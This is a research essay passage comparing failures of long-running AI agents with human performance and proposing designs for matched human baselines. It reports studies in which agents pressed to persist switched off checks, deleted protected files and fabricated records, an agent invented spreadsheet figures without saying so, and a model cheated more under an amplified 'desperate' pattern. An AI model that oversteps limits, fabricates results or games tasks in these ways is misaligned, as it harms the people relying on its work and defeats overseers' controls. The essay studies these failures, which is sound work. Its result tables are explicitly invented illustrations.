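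The evidence that people skip routine checks comes mostly from busy workplaces. *What are the predictors of hand hygiene compliance* found that staff in four intensive-care units cleaned their hands on 56.9% of the 712 occasions that called for it. They did so more often when it protected them (61.7%) than when it protected the patient (42.5%). If the same is true of other checks, people may be more careful than an agent when a mistake could hurt them, but no more careful when it could hurt only a customer.

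*The impact of workload on hand hygiene compliance* covered a much larger set of 42,349 occasions for hand hygiene and found that compliance held steady until staff faced nearly 30 occasions an hour, then fell. Work this busy is the opposite of a slow, solitary job, so these figures show that people skip checks, but we can't use them to estimate how often a lone shopkeeper would.

Corrections also wear off in people. *Effectiveness over time of a multimodal intervention to improve compliance* reports that a hygiene programme in one intensive-care unit improved compliance, but that most of the improvements began to fade after about a year. Claudius, the agent that ran Anthropic's office shop, relapsed within days of a correction.

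People quit too. Many of the isolated soldiers did, mostly complaining of boredom and restlessness. Agents have given other reasons, such as the claim that a business had closed, although a human presenter might also complain, as the radio agent did, that nobody was listening.

No comparable person has presented a radio show for 84 days, so deciding whether near-identical output is specific to machines depends on common sense and a plausible mechanism. Boredom tends to push people towards something new, whereas language models can tend to repeat themselves. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes earlier research in which a model became more likely to produce a sentence the more often that sentence had appeared in the context. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) calls a similar decline in long outputs "fatigue", but defines it by measurements such as falling attention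 to the original prompt, which are unrelated to tiredness.

Even so, people in scripted jobs repeat themselves for years, and a lone presenter with no audience might also settle on a template. To test whether a station's model repeats phrases because they are already in its history, Andon Labs could remove them from the history and restart the model.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Repetition is one example of a broader problem. A model's output becomes part of its input, so any mistakes in the output may make further mistakes more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call this self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*.

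Each model had a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns.

A constant risk of error could also produce that result, but accuracy on individual turns fell too. Sinha and colleagues scored each addition from the model's previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make the next turn wrong, as it could in Mittal's bookkeeping task.

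To find the cause, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower on turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further. In models with more than 200 billion parameters, the effect of length almost disappeared, but the effect of errors did not. A possible explanation is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

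Sinha and colleagues contrast this with people, who usually improve with practice, but the main text of their paper includes no human participants. Other experiments make the contrast less clear. In *People are more error-prone after committing an error*, Adkins, Zhang and Lee (2024) found that people were less accurate after a mistake even when they had plenty of time to respond. Their new mistakes also tended to repeat the earlier one.

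People often slow down after an error, but this doesn't always improve accuracy and can accompany a decline, as Fievez, Derosiere and colleagues (2022) note in *Post-error Slowing Reflects the Joint Impact of Adaptive and Maladaptive Processes*. When a task is so hard that errors are common, people instead slow down after their rare correct answers, according to *Examining post-error performance in a complex multitasking environment*. Some of the slowing may therefore be a reaction to surprise rather than caution.

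These experiments measure what happens soon after a mistake. They don't show that a person does worse on the hundredth sum because the previous 99 contain errors. A direct human version would be cheap to run. Researchers could give people a ledger in which a chosen share of the entries is wrong, ask them to continue it, and check whether their own entries become less accurate as that share rises.

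### Whether newer models still do this

Sinha and colleagues also found a remedy for self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Leading models now routinely reason before they answer, so the problem might seem solved.

Incorrect solutions in a model's context can still lower its accuracy on some tasks. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models harder problems along with one or two incorrect solutions, and told the models to check those solutions first. On one set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 65% to 41% with one wrong solution and to 30% with two. Labelling a solution as incorrect did not remove the effect.

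The strongest models lost much less accuracy. Across four mathematics contests, GPT-5's accuracy changed by between +1 and −6 percentage points, and Gemini 3 Pro's by between +1 and −4. The published figures for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro are identical on one contest, so one of them may be a copying error. Each contest contributed only 10 to 21 problems. The incorrect solutions came from other models, so the results show that models can follow errors they see, whoever made them. There appear to be no direct tests of the leading models of late 2026, although *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) offers a chain of 196 dependent tool calls as evidence that errors need not accumulate this way.

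If errors in the history do harm, erasing them may help, and some evidence from small models supports this. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that small coding models did 6.1 percentage points worse when they saw their own failed program, but no worse when they saw a similar amount of correct code from other tasks. However, the disadvantage had disappeared in the largest model tested, which had only seven billion parameters.

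For newer agents, erasing an error from the history can hurt performance if the error's consequences remain. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026). In one experiment, an agent had entered a wrong value in a plan. When the researchers added a note that identified the error and gave the correct value, the next agent got 66% of its remaining targets right, compared with 51% after an uninformative note. When they rewrote the history to look as if the first agent had entered the correct value, the next agent got 44% right, compared with 50% with the original history. The plan still contained the wrong value, but the rewritten history gave the next agent no reason to fix it.

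A second experiment resembles the late deliveries in Vending-Bench. The agents worked with imitations of everyday apps, and the researchers controlled both whether a change to the data had taken effect and whether the agent's history reported success. The percentages are the share of tasks completed:

| | History reported success | History reported failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change had taken effect | 49% | 38% |
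| Change had not taken effect | 28% | 45% |

The false report of success did the most damage. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of mistake in an agent that overlooked an error message and carried on as though its command had worked. But a shopkeeper who received a false delivery confirmation would probably also send someone to stock the shelves. The Vending-Bench agent's failure to check again later is more likely to be specific to machines, though that is a guess without human data on late deliveries.

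These results limit the case for context resets. In an example from *AMBER* (2026), two web agents each tried an invalid command. One kept a note of the error, never tried the command again and finished in nine steps. The other overwrote its note, used the command eight times and finished in 24 steps. A reset is safer if the saved notes include what went wrong and what still needs fixing.

### Perseveration and throwing good money after bad

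Perseveration means keeping to a rule after the results show that it no longer works. *Habits, Goals, and Behavioral Signs of Cognitive Perseveration on Wisconsin Card-Sorting Tasks* (Kopp, Al-Hafez and Steinke, 2023) studies it with a test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. An agent that repeats a failed command looks similar, but a person who perseveres in the card test has just been told that the answer was wrong. An agent may send a second order only because the first has dropped out of its context window. Evaluators should therefore check whether the evidence against an action was still in the agent's context before they call repeating it perseveration.

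Escalating commitment means putting more into a failing choice because of what one has already invested. In a classic experiment, people were most likely to do this when they had made the original choice themselves. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, repeated the experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had $20 million to divide between two parts of a company. The model instead gave less to a failing division it had chosen earlier (an average of $4.65 million) than to one a predecessor had chosen ($5.18 million).

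In another version, Barkett and colleagues told the model to play a finance executive who had championed the failing division for two decades, owned stock options tied to it, and was facing a divorce and a child's college fees. The model then gave that division an average of 69% of the money. This doesn't establish that the model has the human bias under pressure, because the stock options gave the character a selfish reason to support the division, and the model may have been acting out the kind of person the prompt described. People given the same character to play might have done the same.

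The experiment is still relevant to long trials, because many of them also give the agent a role with something at stake. But neither habit closely matches escalating complaints. An agent that demands $30,000 over a $272.50 order isn't investing more in a failing plan. A customer whose messages nobody answers would be a closer comparison.

### When the harness says to keep going

Some failures that seem to be the agent's may come from its instructions. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave four models three tasks that nobody could complete without breaking a documented rule. In one, the agent had to bring a store of records under its size limit. Deleting everything the rules allowed wasn't enough, and the remaining records were under a legal hold. The right response was to stop and report the problem.

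The researchers then added an instruction not to stop until the task was finished, and up to six reminders whenever the agent tried to stop early. The share of runs with a violation rose from 29.2% to 58.3%. Some agents switched off the check that blocked them. One deleted the protected files, then filled in their index entries with invented details.

In other runs, the reminders stayed on but a simulated user also replied at each checkpoint. The last column combines the counts for all four models:

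| Condition | Three open-weight models | One commercial model | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added instruction to persist | 38.9% | 0% | 29.2% |
| Told to persist, no user | 68.8% | 27.1% | 58.3% |
| Silent user | 47.2% | 16.7% | 39.6% |
| User who agreed | 48.6% | 6.2% | 38.0% |
| User who expressed trust | 65.3% | 6.2% | 50.5% |
| User who asked for reasons | 41.7% | 2.1% | 31.8% |

A user who asked whether the agent was confident in what it had just done, and why, brought violations almost back to their original level. But the questions may account for only part of the improvement. With the open-weight models, the questioning user did better than the silent one by just eight runs out of 144. Every run with a user, even a silent one, also paused for approval before the agent first changed a file or database, and the pause may have helped.

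No people attempted these tasks, so we can't say that the rise in violations is specific to machines. An employee whose manager keeps telling them to finish might also break the rules. The US Air Force guards who broke rules did so to relieve boredom, not because they were pressed to finish. A fair test would give people the same documents, impossible task and six reminders.

Removing the reminders has a drawback, because the instruction to persist raised the share of runs that produced a valid solution from 60.0% to 78.9% on a separate set of difficult optimisation problems. A safeguard with a smaller drawback is to have the agent write down what each decision is based on. In the three models that Lee and colleagues tested this way, it cut violations from 51.4% to 35.4% with no user present, although one model didn't improve.

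### The same office work by people and agents

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) directly compares people and agents on shorter tasks. The researchers recorded 48 freelance workers and four agent systems on 16 office tasks, such as analysing data, writing reports and designing a logo. Three people attempted each task. The researchers then used a language model to divide the recordings into steps and match them.

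By this measure, people and agents worked similarly, sharing 83% of their steps, almost always in the same order. But within each step, the agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including design, while people mostly used ordinary software. Agents took 88% less time on the tasks that both completed, but their overall success rates were 32.5–49.5% lower.

Two human habits could matter in long trials. Skilled workers often checked intermediate results, and people reread their instructions as they worked, especially on longer tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may reread because they can't remember every detail. If so, an agent that holds the instructions in its context may lack the same reason to reread them. Scheduled rereading might have helped Luna, the AI shop manager that forgot its own attendance policy.

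The most worrying difference was invention. One agent couldn't extract the figures from pictures of bills, so it made up plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet without saying they were invented. Another couldn't read the company reports it had been given, so it used different ones from the internet. Albayaydh and colleagues describe models' related tendency to fill in missing details with plausible values when they should ask.

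This comparison doesn't show that people would have been honest in the agent's place. The pictures were easy for people to read, so they had no reason to invent anything. A matched test would give people bills they couldn't read and count how many admitted it. Research fraud shows that people do invent results, but not how often lone workers would do so on a task like this.

Poor vision may not fully explain the agent's behaviour either. After the researchers showed the agent how a person had done the task, it looked at the bills one at a time and extracted the figures correctly. It could do this at least with a demonstration, so its original failure was partly one of performance rather than ability.

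The study isn't a matched human baseline. The freelancers could use any software they liked, and about a quarter of their workflows involved AI tools. They also had good client ratings, which they presumably wanted to keep. The agents date from 2025, and recent models may well fabricate less.

### Whether distress talk is borrowed

An agent can sound like a castaway when it writes that its business empire faces annihilation. One explanation is that language models train on human writing that includes prison memoirs, explorers' diaries and fiction about people and machines left alone. A model given a similar story may continue it in a similar style. If so, the similar wording doesn't show that the agent's words have the same cause as a castaway's.

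Experiments on training support part of this argument. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) measured distressed language in several families of models. Models from three families expressed similar amounts of distress before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That training increased distressed language in Google's Gemma and reduced it in the other two. Later training on just 280 pairs of calm and distressed answers cut Gemma's rate of highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3%. Such large changes under the same test conditions suggest that distressed language depends heavily on how a developer trains the model.

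The distress follows events and can affect behaviour, which suggests that it is not merely copied. Soligo and colleagues gave models impossible puzzles and rejected every answer. Over eight turns, the average frustration in the larger Gemma model's replies rose from 1.5 to 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Reassuring messages reduced it, much as they might for a person.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) identified patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts. While the model worked on a programming task that it could not solve honestly, the "desperate" pattern grew stronger after each failure. When the researchers strengthened the pattern artificially, the model cheated more often, so the pattern clearly affects more than word choice. These results don't show whether the model feels anything.

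Both sides can be right, because Anthropic found that the model inherits these patterns from its training text and that they influence its behavior. A borrowed pattern can still respond to setbacks in a human-like way. Like the isolated soldiers' silence, calm language doesn't prove that nothing is wrong, since the model sometimes cheated more without showing any emotion in its writing.

None of these experiments shows that isolation causes the distress. Soligo and colleagues triggered it by repeatedly telling the model it was wrong, which is closer to having a harsh supervisor than to being alone. Distress under rejection is also not a general trait of language models. More than 70% of the larger Gemma model's eight-turn conversations contained highly frustrated language, compared with less than 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

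An evaluator could test whether an agent's despairing messages are a reaction to silence or borrowed from stories by giving it the same unanswered requests in two versions. One would record only that no reply had arrived, and the other would say that everyone had abandoned the agent. If only the second version produced despairing messages, borrowing from stories would be the better explanation. If both did, the evaluator could next reply promptly but leave the underlying problem unsolved. An agent that still wrote despairing messages would be reacting to the problem rather than to the lack of company.

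## Designing and running a matched human baseline

To find out whether people share an agent's failures, researchers must give a group of people the agent's job under the agent's conditions and count how many fail in the same way. Few have done this well. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from tests of AI models in *Position* and concluded that current methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard, cites their work in noting that samples are often too small, that recruitment can favour certain kinds of people, and that researchers sometimes shorten the test for people to save money. Developers' reports also have gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with the standard and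 found noticeable differences.

Borrowing a baseline from a similar job is risky. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) and *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) all report human baselines for simulated businesses, and their results disagree sharply.

| Simulated job | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online shop supplied by Chinese wholesalers, 365 days | 3 with no e-commerce experience | People ended with 3.7 times the assets of the best agent |
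| Football club, 20 years | 6 first-time players | 4 failed early; the best finished at the bottom of the models' ranking |
| Online clothes shop, 30–45 days | 11 with e-commerce experience | People averaged 0.708 out of 1 and the best model 0.700 |

The studies' designs may explain part of the disagreement. In the first study, people used a dashboard and the agents used text tools. In the third, people could retry a task once, and the researchers used one selected result per task.

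### The question and the people

An evaluator can count how often people leave a machine empty for three days while goods sit in storage, but "Would a person have coped?" is too vague to test. The evaluator needs a matched baseline to explain why an agent failed this way, and the usual team's record to decide whether the agent or the team should get the job.

The evaluator should write down the definition of failure and the planned analysis before anyone starts. Otherwise, they may be tempted to pick whichever definition suits the results. *People escalate against a competitor labelled human* (2026), an experiment with 1,395 participants, followed the usual practice of registering the plan in advance and listing later amendments. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusions.

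Whom to recruit depends on the claim the baseline is meant to support. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits claims about human ability in general, but a shop owner wants to know about people who could plausibly be hired for the job.

Familiarity with the work also affects performance, separately from skill. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), skilled contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code. An agent usually has broad knowledge but no experience with the business, so the fairest human match is a competent newcomer. Testing complete beginners would understate how well people do, and testing the shop's existing manager would overstate it.

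Some differences remain whoever takes part. Volunteers' tolerance for solitude makes human results look better, while agents benefit from models' prior knowledge of a test. Colleagues of the researchers may know about the test too, and Srivastava and colleagues sensibly barred people from attempting tasks they had written.

Remote participants may also hand a dull job to an AI agent, in which case the baseline measures an AI instead of a person. METR recorded its contractors' screens and audio to prevent cheating. For a job lasting several days, having participants work in a supervised room is safer than having them work on home computers, although being watched probably makes people more diligent.

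### How many people, and what they cost

Suppose that nobody in the group fails. If each person's true chance of failing is p, the chance that all n people succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| People, none of whom failed | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
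| 59 | 5% |

All three people in the wholesale study acted in all 730 decision periods of the year, while many agents did nothing in large numbers of them. But with only three people, this result is still compatible with a true lapse rate as high as 63% of people.

Comparing two failure rates takes more people when the rates are close. If agents fail 60% of the time and people 20%, a standard calculation gives about 23 runs on each side for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 30% and 20%, it gives about 294. Thirty people are therefore a reasonable minimum for studying failures that are much more common in agents than in people, but far too few for ranking an agent against people with a similar failure rate.

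The calculation assumes that each run comes from a different person. Raghuvanshi and colleagues collected results from 11 people for 33 combinations of task and starting conditions. One unusually careful person can affect several of those results, so they contain less information about people than results from 33 separate participants would.

A company that tests agents can afford the wages for a human baseline. A simulated year takes about 27 hours at the pace of Backlund and Petersson's player. At $50 an hour, that is about $1,360 per person, or $41,000 for thirty people. Recruitment, rooms and supervision would add to this. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a developer who omits a human baseline because of its cost might give a rough estimate of that cost, which readers need to judge whether the cost justifies the omission.

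A pilot with two or three people is worth paying for. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), people did unexpectedly badly in the pilot. The researchers suspected that the unfamiliar interface was the cause, so they added a visual display. Without the pilot, they might have reported an interface problem as a limit of human reasoning.

### Instructions, tools and memory

People should receive the agent's instructions word for word, even odd ones such as an order to continue without help. Raghuvanshi and colleagues gave their experts the same written briefing, 29 tools and limit on the number of actions as the agents. A simple interface let the experts use the tools without writing commands.

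Even a simple screen prevents people from entering badly formatted commands, so an evaluator should leave that failure out of the comparison. A dashboard can favour people further, because it may display low stock that an agent would discover only by checking. But experts without their usual shop software may do worse than they would at their own desks. Giving a few extra participants the dashboard would show how much it affects performance.

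Reminders to people and agents need the same wording and, as far as possible, the same trigger. An agent usually gets a reminder when it replies without a tool call. A person using buttons never does this, so the nearest equivalent is a reminder after a set period of inactivity. The evaluator has to choose the period, and a short one will interrupt people who are thinking.

Memory is the hardest feature to match. In the football simulation, Wang and colleagues started a new conversation with each model at every decision point and gave it a summary of the club, the model's last ten actions and a notebook the model had written. A person can't choose to forget why they bought a striker last season, so people have an advantage on long tasks, especially when the reason for a decision was never written down.

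The difference in memory can also favour the agent, which can reread the exact text in its context window while a person half remembers a price. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* reduced this difference by showing people a running log of their own actions. A matched baseline should provide a log like this, let people scroll back only as far as the agent can, and give them the same kind of notebook the agent has. Someone who remembers a delivery without looking it up will still have an advantage.

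Bringing in a new person at each context reset would remove that advantage, but it would also remove any tiredness.

### Hours, nights and company

Differences in speed can bias the comparison. In *Game2Player* (2026), people played video games in real time while the models could pause the game at every step, which favoured the models wherever quick reactions mattered. Raghuvanshi and colleagues avoided this problem by advancing the shop's clock according to the actions taken, so thinking slowly used up no simulated time. But this means two people can spend very different numbers of hours on the same simulated month.

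Nobody can safely work for 27 hours without sleep, so the work could reasonably be split into four days of just under seven hours, each with a fixed lunch break and two short rests. Shi and colleagues spread their simulated year over five calendar days. Sleep restores people's attention each night, so this baseline probably understates how badly people would do if they worked as continuously as an agent. Resetting the agent's context each night would not be a fair equivalent of sleep.

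Evenings at home raise a similar problem. Participants see their families, complain about the simulated wholesaler and may think of a better pricing plan. This relieves their solitude and probably makes them look steadier, though trouble at home could have the opposite effect. Researchers can ask participants not to seek advice about the task, and can record how they slept and how much company they had, but shouldn't try to control their private lives.

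During working hours, a participant can sit alone in a room with no phone except for emergencies. The researchers should not chat with participants at lunch or ask how the business is going. If they must say something, they should give every participant the same short message.

Attention checks can distort this kind of study because inattention is part of what it measures. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) excluded three of 62 participants in one part of its research for failing such checks, which is reasonable when inattention is only a nuisance. The checks also interrupt the work, and participants can infer from them that someone is monitoring them. Comprehension questions asked before the job starts can test whether people understood the rules without causing either problem.

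### Varying length, solitude and feedback separately

To separate the effects of length, solitude and feedback, researchers need to vary one at a time across groups, assign people to the groups at random, and run the agents under the same conditions.

In the design below, the first group works under the original trial's conditions, and each other group has one of those conditions eased. The table includes invented results to show how the comparisons work.

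| Group | Worker | Replies to questions | Reports of mistakes | People who stopped ordering | Agent runs that stopped ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | One throughout | None | None | 12 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Relief | A new one each quarter of the year | None | None | 3 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Colleague | One throughout | Within minutes | None | 11 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| Error reports | One throughout | None | Daily | 12 of 30 | 18 of 30 |

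Comparing the "relief" and "original conditions" groups isolates the effect of how long one worker stays on the task. The simulated year is equally long in both groups, but no worker in the relief group does more than a quarter of it. For agents, relief means resetting the context on the same dates while keeping notes and files. If new workers lose important information at the handover, the comparison will understate the harm from long stints.

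Shortening a task is a less reliable way to study length, because it often makes the task easier too. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied the length of a puzzle by giving an agent between one and five symbols whose effects it had to discover. An agent with five symbols worked for longer, but it also had more to discover. Using the same simulated year in every group avoids this problem.

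The "colleague" group isolates the effect of solitude, provided that the colleague uses the same script with people and agents and knows nothing beyond the instructions. But a colleague provides both help and company, so a fifth group could have someone to chat with who refuses to discuss the shop. Comparing that group with "original conditions" would show the effect of company, and comparing it with "colleague" would show the effect of help. An evaluator could run the same versions with agents, though if chat improved an agent's performance, that wouldn't show the agent had been lonely.

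The "error reports" group gets feedback in a daily message that lists the previous day's mistakes but not how to fix them. The other groups should get a daily message of the same length with no information about mistakes. Otherwise, any benefit of the error reports might come from the interruption rather than the feedback.

In the invented results, relief reduces stopping by 30 percentage points in people (95% confidence interval roughly 9 to 51), and a colleague reduces it by 33 points in agents (95% confidence interval roughly 10 to 57). Both groups often fail under the original conditions, but on these results people would need shorter shifts, while agents would need somebody to ask.

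Thirty runs per group can be enough to detect a large effect of relief within people or within agents, but too few to show that relief helps people more than agents. The two effects differ by 27 points, with a margin of error of about 32 points.

The four-group design would cost about $163,000 in human wages. For judging one particular trial, it is better than using all eight combinations of the three conditions, with 15 runs in each. The eight-group design would need the same number of runs and give more precise comparisons, each between two sets of 60 runs. But its results would be averages over easier and harder conditions, and only 15 people would face the trial as the agent did. If none of those 15 failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%.

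### Pay

An agent works without wages, so no level of pay for the human group is neutral. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends strong incentives because a poorly motivated group produces too low a baseline, which can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Strong incentives are good for finding out what people can do, but to learn how they would behave in an ordinary tedious job, it is better to pay what such a job pays.

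*Incentive-Tuning* (2026) distinguishes bonuses for performance, completion and luck. A completion bonus is the worst choice here, because it discourages quitting. A modest performance bonus is easier to defend, since most agents in these trials are told to maximise profit. But it should not make quitting the sensible choice, as METR's pay scheme sometimes did.

Studies with several sessions usually try hard to keep participants from dropping out. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) recommends paying after every session and spreading bonuses across the study, possibly with payments that rise over time. Paying after each session is fair and worth copying. Rising payments would reduce dropout but also make people look more persistent than they would be on a flat wage.

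The simplest arrangement is a flat hourly wage for all time worked, paid daily, with a small bonus based on the business's results up to the point where the participant stopped. But hourly pay also rewards sitting in front of the screen doing nothing. Idle time should be visible in the record of actions, as long as the analysis doesn't count attendance as work.

### Recording the work and counting those who leave

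*Realtime-Bench* (2026) recorded outcomes, screens and the time of every key press, mouse movement and click it used as input. A long baseline needs the same records, plus all messages, notes and reminders. Asking people to think aloud would bring the record closer to an agent's transcript but might keep them alert. A less intrusive option is to ask both people and agents, at the end of each simulated week, to write one sentence about how the business is going.

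Evaluators can also use the log to define quitting. In one run described by Shi and colleagues, an agent based on Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its shop could not recover, then did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 decision periods but never formally left. A person might likewise stop working but keep the window open. The evaluator should apply the same rule to both, such as counting either as having quit after ten periods in which work was waiting and they took no useful action.

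Stopping early isn't always a failure. When Luo and colleagues let agents decide when to finish, DeepSeek-V3's tool calls on a genetics puzzle fell from about 71 to 12, but its score rose slightly. Stopping should therefore count as quitting only if it leaves known work undone.

Many baselines leave out the people who did badly. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) had 21 to 30 people play each game and analysed the top one, three and five. According to *VISTA* (2026), the official human baseline for each level of the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3 uses only players who completed that level. These choices suit studies of skilled or successful play, but in a study of breakdowns they would make human failure look much rarer than it is. If each person has a 40% chance of failing, the best of three people fails only about 6% of the time. Allowing a retry has a similar effect, since a person with a 40% chance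 of failing each independent attempt would fail both only 16% of the time.

When the baseline measures how often people quit, leaving because of boredom, frustration or hopelessness counts as quitting. Leaving because of illness or a family emergency does not, and survival analysis can treat that person's run as censored on the day they left. Someone who has not seen the results should classify the reasons, using rules written in advance. Some cases will stay doubtful, because a person who left out of boredom may say their internet failed. The analysis is worth running twice, once with the doubtful cases counted as quitting and once with them censored.

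Raghuvanshi and colleagues use a similar rule for agents. They keep and score runs in which an agent quits or wrongly declares itself finished, and repeat only runs that a technical fault interrupted. A person would remember the interrupted run, so a new participant has to replace them.

When people leave early, every other failure is harder to count. In an invented example, 30 people start a job. Six come to believe that the business has closed, nine leave before making that mistake, and 15 finish without making it.

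| Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Leave out the nine who left | 6 of 21 (29%) |
| Assume none of the nine would have failed | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Assume all nine would have failed | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The first figure is the most common kind and the least trustworthy. It assumes that the people who left were like those who stayed, but confused people may be more likely to leave. A report should give the range from 20% to 50% and state that six people made the mistake while they were working. This range is narrow enough to be useful if an agent's rate is 80%, but a rate of 40% falls inside it, so the dropouts would make that comparison inconclusive.

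Comparisons between groups should count every participant in their assigned group, whether or not they finished. If the people who find solitude hardest quit, those who remain will be unusually tolerant of it, and comparing only finishers will make solitude look less harmful than it is. Medical researchers use the same rule, called intention to treat, when patients stop taking a drug.

A single score can hide when and why a person stopped. In the football study, Wang and colleagues multiply a positive score by 0.8 × (t/T)^1.5 when a run ends early, where t is the time reached and T is the full length. The penalty is the same whether the person quits or goes bankrupt. Someone who leaves halfway keeps 28% of their score, and someone who leaves after 19 of the 20 years keeps 74%. The rule is fair for a ranking, but a low score could mean good management that ended early or poor management for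 twenty years. Evaluators who care about endurance should report stopping times separately from performance up to that point.

### Consent and the limits of matching

Participants should know before they start how long the job could last, what the researchers will record, how payment works and that they can leave at any time without giving a reason. Participants in *Game2Player* learned in advance that the researchers would record their play and that they could stop. *M3-BENCH* (2026), which compares people and agents in games where interests partly conflict, also briefly explains the study's purpose at the end. The consent form should describe boredom and frustration plainly, without alarming warnings like those in Orne's experiment.

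A right to quit means little if people lose their pay by using it. The payment page in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) offered £7 for a session of up to 50 minutes, but reserved the right to withhold payment from anyone who quit early. Over 27 hours, a similar rule could deprive someone who quit on the last afternoon of more than $1,300. This would be unfair and would spoil the data on quitting.

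A participant may announce, as an agent might, that the business is closed. This could be a move within the simulation or a wish to leave the study. The study should therefore have a separate exit button that stops the automatic reminders, and the instructions should explain that the reminders continue until the participant presses it.

Human participants have a button to quit and the agent doesn't, so no acceptable human baseline can reproduce what happens when a harness keeps prompting an agent that has firmly refused to continue. People will look more dignified than the agent partly because they could leave. The fairest comparison ends at the first clear refusal, for both people and the agent. Anything the agent writes after that should be described separately.

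Researchers also shouldn't ask volunteers to miss sleep, live without human contact for weeks, give up their means of calling for help or believe that a job will never end. Researchers can leave the finishing date unspecified if the consent form gives a maximum length. An ethics board should approve the plan first, and someone independent should be able to stop the study for a participant who seems unwell. These safeguards make participants less alone than the agent was, and probably steadier.

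Researchers can change the agent's trial when one of its conditions would be unacceptable for people. If people must have evenings off, a finishing date and an emergency contact, a second set of agent runs could include scheduled pauses, the same finishing date and one address where messages always get a reply. Comparing the two sets would show whether these safeguards would have prevented the agent's failure.

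### What to publish

The published data should have one row for every person who started, including those who left in the first hour. Each row should list the person's relevant experience, assigned group, hours, actions, breaks, pay, failures and reason for leaving. The report should also include the full instructions, screenshots of the interface and the exact rules for counting failures. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for uncertainty ranges as well as averages, and for both the time allowed and the time people spent.

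Raw screen recordings are harder to share safely, since they may show names or private messages. *Game2Player* stored names separately from recordings, which helps but doesn't remove what is visible on the screen. Participants should be able to take part without agreeing to have their recordings published.

Future models can also learn the test from detailed logs if these are published. Raghuvanshi and colleagues released ten sample runs and their scoring code but withheld the full simulation for this reason. For a human baseline, a sensible compromise is to publish every participant's row and let independent researchers inspect the complete logs if they agree not to share them. Even if the logs stay private, the row for someone who left on the second morning should include what was on the screen at the time.

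## Restating a trial's conclusions once the human result is known

Trial reports usually include a broader conclusion based on counts of what the agents did. A human result can confirm, weaken or reverse that conclusion, but it doesn't change the counts. If an agent stopped ordering stock in 12 of 30 runs, that is still true however people perform.

### Which human result bears on which claim

| Claim | Whom to compare | Would confirm it | Would weaken it | Would reverse it |
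|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents lack long-term coherence | People under matched conditions | Agents fall further behind people as the run goes on | People fail about as often, after about as long | People fail more often or sooner |
| The agent's behaviour shows a disposition, such as defiance | People under matched conditions, and copies of the agent in altered conditions | Few people do it, and clearer instructions don't stop the agent | Most people do it too | People do it more often than the agent |
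| Agents are unfit for the job | The usual staff, with their breaks and supervisors | Staff do clearly better | Staff do about as well | Staff do worse, and the agent meets any safety limit |

A claim about long-term coherence requires data on when failures happen, as well as how many there are. Suppose agents fail more often than people, but almost all of their failures come in the first hour. The agents are less reliable, but probably not because the job is long, and they might do just as badly on a one-hour task.

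Claims about dispositions are harder to test. If an agent refuses to keep running a shop that it believes has closed, and 25 of 30 people do the same, "defiant" is a poor word for the agent. If only one person refuses, the agent does differ from most people, but it may have misread the rules rather than defied them.

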